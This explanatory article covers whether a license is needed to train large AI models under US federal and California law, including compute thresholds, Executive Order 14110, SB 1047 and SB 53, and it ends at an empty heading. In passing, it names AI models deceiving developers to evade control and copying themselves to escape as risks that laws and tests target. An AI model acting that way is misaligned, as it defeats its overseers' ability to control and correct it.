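# Licensing requirements for training large AI models under US federal and California law

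## What is a license to train an AI model?

A license to train an AI model, also called a permit, is government permission to do the computing that creates the model. Where a law requires a license, a developer who trains a model without one breaks the law, even if the developer never releases the model.

In 2023, neither federal nor California law contained a general requirement to get a license before training an AI model. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed licensing to a Senate subcommittee that May. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a law review article by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), lists licensing as one of the four dominant proposals for regulating AI in the United States, along with disclosure, registration and auditing. People often confuse these proposals. A duty to report a training run to an agency does not mean the developer needs the agency's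 permission, and a developer's promise to test its models does not by itself create a legal duty to test them.

### What happens in a training run

The AI models at issue here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A training run is the computing process that sets these numbers from data. For a language model, the software compares the model's prediction of what comes next in a piece of text with the actual continuation, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

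The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. The first, pre-training, uses vast amounts of data and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model with chosen examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. They then build the model into a product, add filters and other software, and deploy it to customers or their own staff. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. The resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

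A license to train would apply at the start of this sequence, before there is a model to test, while a license to deploy would apply near the end. But the stages overlap. Developers alternate post-training with testing and keep fine-tuning models after release, so a licensing law would have to specify which of these activities count as training.

### How to estimate training compute

Most US laws and bills on the subject identify the largest models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, as distinct from FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed. Several of these laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

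A short formula gives a good estimate for language models:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes in training. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on how model performance grows with scale, explains the factor of 6. Making a prediction takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, in effect one multiplication and one addition. Working backward from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4 more.

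A model with 500 billion parameters (5×10^11) trained on 40 trillion tokens (4×10^13) would require 6 × (5×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 1.2×10^26 FLOP, 20% above the 10^26 threshold. With 30 trillion tokens, the same model would require 9×10^25 FLOP, below the threshold. These sizes are plausible. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), an influential study of how to divide a computing budget between model size and data, projected by one of its methods that a model with 520 billion parameters should train on 43.5 trillion tokens, requiring 1.36×10^26 FLOP. Another of its methods put the ideal for the same model at only 13.4 trillion tokens.

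Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for any given token, so N counts only these active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists the model Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Its training compute on 17 trillion tokens is about 1.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give a figure about thirty times too high.

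Reinforcement learning also changes the multiplier. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10 operations per parameter per token: 2 to generate answers, 2 for the reference copy of the model that often scores them, and the usual 6 to update the parameters.

The other way to estimate compute is from the hardware. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilization, which is the share of peak speed they actually reach. For large runs, utilization is typically 30 to 50 percent. If a developer has 50,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second and run at 40 percent utilization, the run in the example above would take about 69 days. A wrong guess about utilization can change the estimate substantially. In *Thomson* (2026), a technical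 report on a family of much smaller models, the total based on utilization measured at each stage was about 2.2 times what a flat 30 percent would have given.

Which operations to count is also debatable. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends excluding operations used for model versions that the developer discards, and calculations that the chips repeat only to save memory, on the grounds that neither adds to what the final model can do. Both exclusions lower the total, and a legislature need not accept them.

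Some training runs have already passed 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above that level, and Epoch AI has since put Grok 4 at about 5×10^26. These are outside estimates and can be rough. Epoch AI based its GPT-4 figure on secondhand reporting and labels it "speculative", which it defines to mean that the true value could be about 31 times higher or lower. An agency with only such estimates could not tell who had crossed a legal threshold, and the lighter kinds of regulation exist largely to supply the missing information.

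### From disclosure to ban

The table orders six legal duties by how much each lets the government stop. It describes each duty separately, but actual statutes often combine several.

| Duty | What the developer must do | What the government can stop, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish certain information | Nothing in advance; it can punish missing or false statements afterward |
| Notification | Tell an agency about the activity | Nothing in advance; the run may start without the agency's consent |
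| Registration | File with an agency and keep the filing current | Activity by anyone who has not filed; it normally cannot refuse a correct filing |
| Audit | Have someone check its claims or practices against a standard | Nothing by itself; bad findings can lead to penalties or orders later |
| License | Obtain permission first | Any run that lacks approval, before it begins; it can also suspend or revoke a license |
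| Ban | Refrain from the activity | Every run the ban covers, at any time; no application changes this |

A license is much more restrictive than registration because it requires the agency's approval. Guha and colleagues give the example of lobbyists and others who act for foreign governments, who must register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to do that work. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison, but the penalty is for failing to register, and the department does not decide whether the work is a good idea. A vaccine maker must submit its studies, manufacturing details and draft label to the Food and Drug Administration and wait for a decision. If the agency does nothing, the vaccine stays off the market, whereas a registered agent can keep working.

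A requirement can be a license even if the law calls it something else. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it weighs the costs and benefits of each one before approving it, so the registration is a license. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), which governs how federal agencies act, defines "license" to include a permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission". Guha and colleagues point out that a disclosure requirement can also work like a licensing scheme or a ban if only a few companies can afford to comply.

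Audits are hard to rank because their force depends on what happens after a bad result and on whether anyone has settled what the auditor should measure. New York City required bias audits of hiring software, then delayed enforcement twice after receiving many public comments and requests for clarification. A licensing agency would face the same difficulty with more at stake, since it could not approve anything until it knew what to require. *AI Model Registries* (2024) objects to licensing for this reason, arguing that licenses work in mature industries, where people understand which precautions reduce the risk, and that safety testing and security standards for AI had not reached that point. It recommends a registry as a tool in its own right.

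*Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) treats licensing and prohibition as essentially the same, since under a license requirement a product is unlawful until the applicant proves otherwise. This correctly describes the applicant's starting position, but an applicant who meets the licensing standard may then proceed, which a ban does not allow. The comparison holds only if no applicant could meet the standard.

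The main alternative to licensing is enforcement after the fact. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, describes a supervisory authority that enforces mandatory safety standards and punishes violators with fines or even exclusion from the market. Such an authority must find a violation before it can act, whereas a license requires the developer to satisfy the agency first. A license can cover a company or a single activity, and it can apply to training, deployment or both. A system in which a developer must show at each stage that it meets set standards before going on to the next is usually called approval regulation. For a training license, the paper suggests requirements such as a risk assessment before the run begins and protection of the model against theft.

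### Copyright licenses and model licenses

Two other things in AI go by the name of license, and neither involves a regulator's consent.

A copyright license is a private permission. For example, the owner of a newspaper archive may let a developer copy its articles for training, usually for a fee. Copyright law determines whether the developer needs that permission. If the developer needs permission and trains without it, the owner can sue. A court that rules for the owner is protecting the owner's property, and no agency examines the model for safety at any point in this process.

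A model license sets the terms on which a developer releases a finished model. It matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run or modify them. Some of these licenses forbid particular uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) describes developers who may want such restrictions because they consider government regulation too weak or because there is none. The developer grants this kind of license instead of applying for it, and generally has to enforce the terms itself.

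The three are independent of one another. In a country that required government permission to train a model, a company could hold a copyright license for every sentence in its training data and still lack that permission. Having the permission would not protect the company from a copyright suit.

### Where a binding duty comes from

A license requirement needs a source in law, and in the United States there are four likely ones.

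Congress can pass a statute, but a bill binds nobody until both chambers pass it and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. A federal agency can issue a rule, which has the force of law if a statute gives the agency power to make it. The Administrative Procedure Act separates writing a rule from deciding an individual case, and it treats licensing as deciding a case. An agency would typically set the general standards for a training license by rule and then grant or deny each application by order.

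The president can sign an executive order, which is an instruction to the executive branch. An order can impose duties on private companies only if the Constitution or a statute already provides the power to do so. Executive Order 14110, for example, relied in 2023 on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense. A state legislature can also pass its own statute within the limits of the federal Constitution, but Congress can displace it with federal law.

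A company's voluntary commitment is none of these. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 that describe how they plan to manage risks as they build more capable models. A company can rewrite its own framework, and no agency can halt a training run merely because the company skipped a test it had promised there. If the company misled customers or investors about its practices, it may be liable for the deception, but not for training without permission. A legislature can turn the promise into a legal duty by passing a statute that requires companies to publish such a framework and follow it.

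## Was a license required in 2023?

No, in 2023 a company could train an AI model of any size in the United States without permission from the federal government or California. Neither Congress nor the California Legislature had created a general license for training, and no agency could block a training run because the model might be dangerous. The closest thing to federal control was an executive order that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the largest models but let the developers decide whether to train them.

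Some laws required permission for particular products and activities. The Food and Drug Administration had to clear many kinds of medical software before sale, California required permits for testing self-driving cars on public roads, and a company building a data center needed the usual construction permits. These rules applied to the medical product, the car or the building. There was no agency to which a developer could apply for permission to train a general-purpose language model.

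### What federal agencies could do

When Altman testified in May 2023, Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules. Federal agencies had instead promised to act against AI products that broke existing consumer protection and civil rights laws. The next year, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, said in KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* that Congress had "not even come close" to passing an AI safety law.

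The most important of the existing laws was the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and was already investigating OpenAI in July 2023. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app company it had accused of misleading users about facial recognition, to delete the algorithms it had built with users' photos, along with some of the photos. The FTC could therefore sometimes make a company destroy a model, but only after finding a violation, and it could not require a company to apply for permission before training one.

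The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had even less power over developers. It develops standards and measurement methods, but does not license AI developers or fine them. The AI Risk Management Framework it published in January 2023 was voluntary.

To fill some of the gap, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on July 21, 2023, and eight more companies joined in September. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish information on what their models could and could not do. Several of the promises applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and others already on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations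 on substantially the same issues came into force. A company could begin any training run without breaking the testing promise, which only called for tests before release.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden's order went further than the commitments because it instructed an agency to impose duties. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to require reports under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Lawyers later disputed whether the DPA could support this. The deadline was January 28, 2024, so Commerce did not have to require any developer to report in 2023.

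The reporting duty covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, that are very good at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to do such things, and safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model. Any company, organization or individual with a large enough computing cluster also had to report it.

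**What they had to report.** A developer had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and what security protected them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and what the company had done to improve safety.

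NIST had 270 days to write guidance for red-team tests. Until the guidance existed, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on a few named subjects, including biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to replicate itself. This reporting requirement covers testing that the company "has conducted", and section 4.2 does not expressly require any testing. Owners of clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

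**The thresholds.** It is hard to know before training whether a model will turn out to have dangerous abilities, so the order also used numbers. Commerce had to set the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence, and update them regularly. Until it did so, these interim thresholds applied:

| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
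|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations used in training |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences | More than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations used in training |
| Computing clusters | Machines in a single data center, connected at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI |

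The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is compute, N is parameters and D is training tokens, a model with 10 billion parameters would reach 10^23 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens. The order was somewhat unclear about smaller biological models, because its definition of a dual-use foundation model excluded anything below tens of billions of parameters, while the interim threshold applied to "any model" above a stated amount of compute.

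The cluster threshold is a speed, while the model thresholds are total numbers of operations. A cluster at exactly 10^20 operations per second would need about 11.6 days at its theoretical maximum to perform 10^26 operations, or 29 days at 40 percent utilization. A smaller cluster can do the same work over a longer period. The 50,000 chips that could finish a run of 1.2×10^26 operations in about 69 days have a combined peak of 5×10^19 operations per second, half the cluster threshold, so the order would have required a report on that model but not on the cluster.

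No model then on the market exceeded the general threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. Grok-3, which exceeded the threshold, came out the next month. The reporting duty also covered planned training, so it may have applied to some runs that companies were preparing in 2024.

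**Foreign customers of US cloud companies.** The order relied on a different statute for these customers, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. Biden directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their computers to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The interim test was narrower here because training had to use more than 10^26 operations and also run on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. The 69-day run on 50,000 chips would not have met this test.

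One of these cloud provisions came close to a permission requirement. Many foreign customers buy US cloud services through resellers abroad. Under the proposed regulations, the US provider would have had to forbid a foreign reseller to offer its services unless the reseller reported each foreign customer's large training run. But a reseller that filed the reports could keep selling, and its customers could keep training, whatever the reports contained. Biden's message to Congress, printed as *House Document 118-75*, accurately described these rules as "record-keeping and reporting requirements".

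The rest of section 4.2 also required only notification. A developer planning a run of 1.2×10^26 operations would have had to tell Commerce about its plan and its security. It could then have started at once, since the section contained no application form, waiting period or standard to meet. If red-team tests had shown the finished model giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, the developer would have had to report that too. But section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to stop the training or block the release, so the government would have needed another law to act on the danger.

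The order could not easily have made the FTC into a licensing body either. Its definition of "agency" excluded independent regulatory agencies such as the FTC. Where it mentioned such agencies in connection with critical infrastructure, it only encouraged them to act.

### California's executive order and SB 294

California did less than the federal government to regulate AI developers in 2023, although most of the leading developers were based there. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23 on September 6. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom wants to shape AI's future. Can California lead the way?* (2023) described the order as setting the stage for potential regulation. It said the governor and lawmakers had until then been cautious about regulating a technology they might not fully understand.

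The State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023) concerned the state's own use of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and other content. It gave agencies 60 days to report to the governor on the most useful applications and their risks, and to list their own high-risk uses. Emergency and cybersecurity officials had until March 2024 to analyze threats to the energy system. Other agencies had to write guidelines for buying and using AI, prepare safe environments for pilot projects, and train state workers. The first report came out in November 2023, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

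None of this put a duty on companies that trained models. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order in its entry *California Executive Order N-12-23 (State use of GenAI)* as applying primarily to government. The order might have affected developers that sold to the state, because it required the state to update its procurement and contract terms by January 2025. A developer that disliked the new terms could decline to sell to the state and still train any model it wanted. The order also directed agencies' lawyers to consider how generative AI might affect the regulations their agencies already administered and to recommend updates. Those recommendations could lead to new rules, but the order itself created none.

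SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, was aimed at developers. Wiener unveiled it on September 13, 2023, a week after Newsom's order. But it was an "intent bill", which states what the Legislature means to do later and gives people something to comment on. Such a bill could not move through the normal process at that time of year, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Even if the Legislature had passed that text, developers would have had no obligations until a second law set the requirements.

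The framework would have required developers of the most advanced models to submit plans describing which risks they tested for, how they would respond to signs of danger, and when they would consider it dangerous to give a model unpredictable new abilities. A reviewing body would have assessed the plans and carried out audits. Developers who failed to take appropriate precautions would have been liable for harm, and large cloud companies would have had to verify their customers' identities. Wiener also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies.

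The framework did not propose letting the reviewing body refuse permission to train. Its stated purpose in assessing the plans was to ensure "uniform transparency" about safety precautions, so SB 294 combined disclosure with audits and liability. A later draft could have given the body a veto, because much of the design was still open. According to TIME, the bill was less than three pages long and left the compute threshold blank. It also did not specify whether companies or individual employees would be liable. On enforcement, Wiener said, "I don't think there's an agency that, tomorrow, could implement this."

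SB 294 never became an AI law, according to a later update to BABL AI's *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud* (2023). Wiener followed it with a full bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

### Who asked for a license

Some of the largest companies were asking for more regulation than either government had proposed. Altman made the best-known request on May 16, 2023, when he testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Sen. Dick Durbin of Illinois said he could not recall large corporations ever coming before the committee to "plead with us to regulate them".

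Altman's spoken and written requests differed. In his opening statement, he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for the development and release of models above a threshold of capabilities, according to a rush transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). His written statement asked for "licensing or registration requirements" (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). Congress could have followed the written version by requiring registration alone, without giving anyone the power to refuse permission.

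Altman was more definite when Sen. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses for specific reforms. His first choice was "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", a phrase also quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. The agency could also revoke licenses. His second was a set of tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, which models would have to pass before deployment. His third was independent audits. Altman did not explain in that answer what a company would have to prove before training, when there would be no model to test.

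Sen. Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which models should need a license. Altman thought the amount of compute would be the easiest measure, with a threshold that could change as algorithms became more efficient, but he preferred to list capabilities. Pressed for examples, he named manipulating people's beliefs or behavior and helping to create novel biological agents. He also told Sen. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted the license for the more powerful systems that would come on the way to artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time.

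Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, also supported a license, but mainly for releasing models. He proposed a process like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which a developer would have to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence, and show outside scientists why the benefits outweighed the harms "in order to get that license". He wanted this review before "widespread deployment", and an agency that could monitor products afterward and recall them. A system that required only what he described would let a company train a dangerous model and keep it in-house.

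Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with both of them about what the law should regulate. IBM wanted "precision regulation", which would regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself, with strict rules for risky uses, such as those affecting elections, and lighter rules for others. Montgomery told Sen. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina that she did not think a new agency was necessary. When he then asked whether a company should need a license to produce one of these tools, she replied, "I think it comes back to some of them potentially, yes." Later, Sen. Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialized agency, and she answered "absolutely". IBM was thus less opposed to licensing than its opening statement suggested, though Montgomery never endorsed a license for training large models as such.

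A leading company's call for licensing gave good reason for suspicion. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which rules that look strict mainly keep out small competitors because only big companies can afford to comply. Altman proposed focusing regulation on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and sparing startups, open-source projects and independent researchers. That would protect small companies only while they stayed small. A company catching up with OpenAI would reach the licensing threshold just as it became a serious rival, when OpenAI would already have its license.

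The senators disagreed about licensing. Graham wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, and Sen. Peter Welch of Vermont took up Graham's comparison with nuclear reactors. Hirono said she could not imagine what kind of licensing scheme could cover something so vast. Sen. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the hearing, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em."

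Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published a proposal nine days later in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It wanted a new agency to license highly capable foundation models. Its suggested requirements came closer to a training license than anything Altman had described. Developers would have to notify the agency before large training runs, assess the risks, have the model tested internally and externally before release, and pass several checkpoints along the way. Microsoft also proposed licensing the data centers that ran the most powerful models. The blueprint left unclear whether the agency could veto a run after receiving notice. If it could not, Microsoft's proposed licensing system would have required only notification at the training stage.

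In September, Blumenthal and Sen. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, followed with a bipartisan framework for an AI law. They proposed an independent oversight body with power to audit companies seeking licenses. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with it. This registration was effectively a license, because developers would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting to qualify. But the framework was about a page long and was not a bill. It set no compute threshold and did not specify whether a developer needed its license before the first training run or only before release.

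## What does California require of frontier developers now?

California requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety information, report serious incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights. It does not require a license to train a model. Most of these duties come from SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect in January 2026. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) describes the law as "commonsense guardrails".

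California came closer to controlling training in 2024, when the Legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to take safety precautions before starting a large training run. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 is its much milder successor.

### SB 1047 and the duties before training

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 as the full bill to follow SB 294, and both houses passed it at the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A run of 1.2×10^26 operations on 50,000 chips for 69 days takes about 83 million chip-hours, so the bill would have covered it if the chips rented for more than about $1.20 an hour.

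Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. Only the Legislature could have changed the dollar figure, apart from adjustments for inflation, so if computing prices had fallen steeply, the law might have stopped covering dangerous models. The bill covered no model that existed in June 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the compute threshold was roughly ten times what any model had used by then.

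Before starting the initial training of a covered model, a developer would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers
- be able to promptly shut down the training, the model and any copies under its control
- adopt a written safety and security protocol, with tests for dangerous abilities and the conditions for a shutdown, specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it
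- make senior staff responsible for compliance, publish the protocol with any necessary redactions, and send that version to the attorney general
- take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

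After training a model, the developer would have had to assess it before releasing it or using it in-house for anything beyond training and evaluation. The bill would have prohibited release and most in-house use if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It would also have required a yearly independent audit from 2026 and a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of any safety incident. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

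### How the regulator dropped out of the bill

The February version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no dollar threshold and created a regulator called the Frontier Model Division. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A developer that made this determination certified it to the Division under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

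A developer that could not rule out the danger could still train. It first had to put security, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place, and it had to give the Division a copy of the protocol. It also could not train if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but it judged that itself.

The Division could review certifications, publish summaries, charge fees and advise the attorney general about violations, but it could not approve or reject a training run. Developers of models without a positive safety determination had to implement all of its applicable guidance, so the Division could have raised the requirements for those developers as a group.

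In June, the Assembly committee removed the exemption for models that developers had certified as safe. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained of a "perpetual catch-22", in which developers needed to know a model's test results before training it but could not test it until it was trained. The committee agreed that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not exist yet. But the Chamber overstated the problem when it said the bill prevented companies from training frontier models altogether, because a developer that could not claim the exemption could still train a model if it took the precautions.

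The committee also proposed something closer to a license. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance before it could use or release a covered model. A private auditor accredited by the Division would have issued the certificate, and only after training. In the July 3 version of the bill, the California Legislature replaced the certificate with a yearly audit, which a developer would not have had to pass before release.

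Amendments on August 15 removed the Division. According to Tech Policy Press, they followed discussions with industry and also replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones. The final bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved regulations, such as updates to the compute threshold, but not models. Instead of the sworn certification, a senior officer of the company would have signed a statement of compliance and sent it to the attorney general no later than 30 days after the model's first use or release.

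### Was SB 1047 a license in disguise?

No version of SB 1047 required a license to train. Under the final text, a developer could finish its protocol, publish it, send the attorney general a copy and start training the same day. The bill required no application or waiting period, and it gave no official the power to refuse a developer permission. The Assembly committee wrote in June that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". The committee supported the bill and was answering its critics, but the bill's text supports the statement.

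The critics had a point, because training a covered model without the required precautions would have been illegal. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, and a judge might have halted a training run before anyone was hurt. But the attorney general would have had to show a violation first, and if the state had done nothing, a company would have been free to train.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* disputes two other objections, that developers would have to "prove" their models safe and that they could go to jail for a mistake. Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, had promoted the claim about jail. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest error would not have been perjury even under the February version. The July version specified that "reasonable assurance" of safety did not mean full or practical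 certainty, and the final version required only reasonable care.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their cost and size, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous as those the bill covered. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that he also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

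Newsom's point about small models is fair, and Biden's executive order used a lower threshold for biological models. But his point supports covering more models, or different ones, and is not a reason to leave the largest without safety duties in the meantime. Newsom also accepted a size threshold a year later, when he signed SB 53 with the same figure of 10^26 operations.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener intended SB 53 to turn the group's recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch", relying on transparency to keep developers accountable.

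### What SB 53 requires

The signed text of *SB 53*, reprinted on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, defines two classes of company. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using or intending to use more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Neither definition includes a minimum training cost.

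The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A developer that used 9×10^25 operations to pre-train a model and another 2×10^25 to refine it would reach 1.1×10^26, which is over the threshold. Only the Legislature can change these definitions, but from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to do so. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them.

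The main duty of a large frontier developer is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

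- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including security for unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models in-house. The company must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

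SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer, which chooses the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous. The state does not approve those thresholds. But a large developer that breaks its own framework can now face a penalty, which may tempt companies to promise less. A company can also rewrite a safeguard it finds too burdensome, as long as it explains the change publicly.

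Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only include the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outsiders took part. Developers can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

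Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and communicates in writing. They are confidential and give the state some information about models that the public may never see.

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, unless the event qualifies on some other ground. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical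 harm, even if nobody had been hurt. SB 53 covers one kind of incident before any harm occurs, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

SB 53 lets the attorney general sue large frontier developers for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. The penalty clause does not cover smaller developers, so a startup with $200 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents but would face no penalty under the clause for failing to. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. That maximum would have been at least $10 million for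 a new model that just passed the bill's cost threshold.

SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to all frontier developers. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from reporting, or punish them for reporting, if they reasonably believe that the company has violated SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority to deal with the problem. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

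These protections cover fewer people than SB 1047's, which extended to all employees and to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. Who is protected matters because the state has few other ways to find out that a company is ignoring its framework.

### Training data and audits

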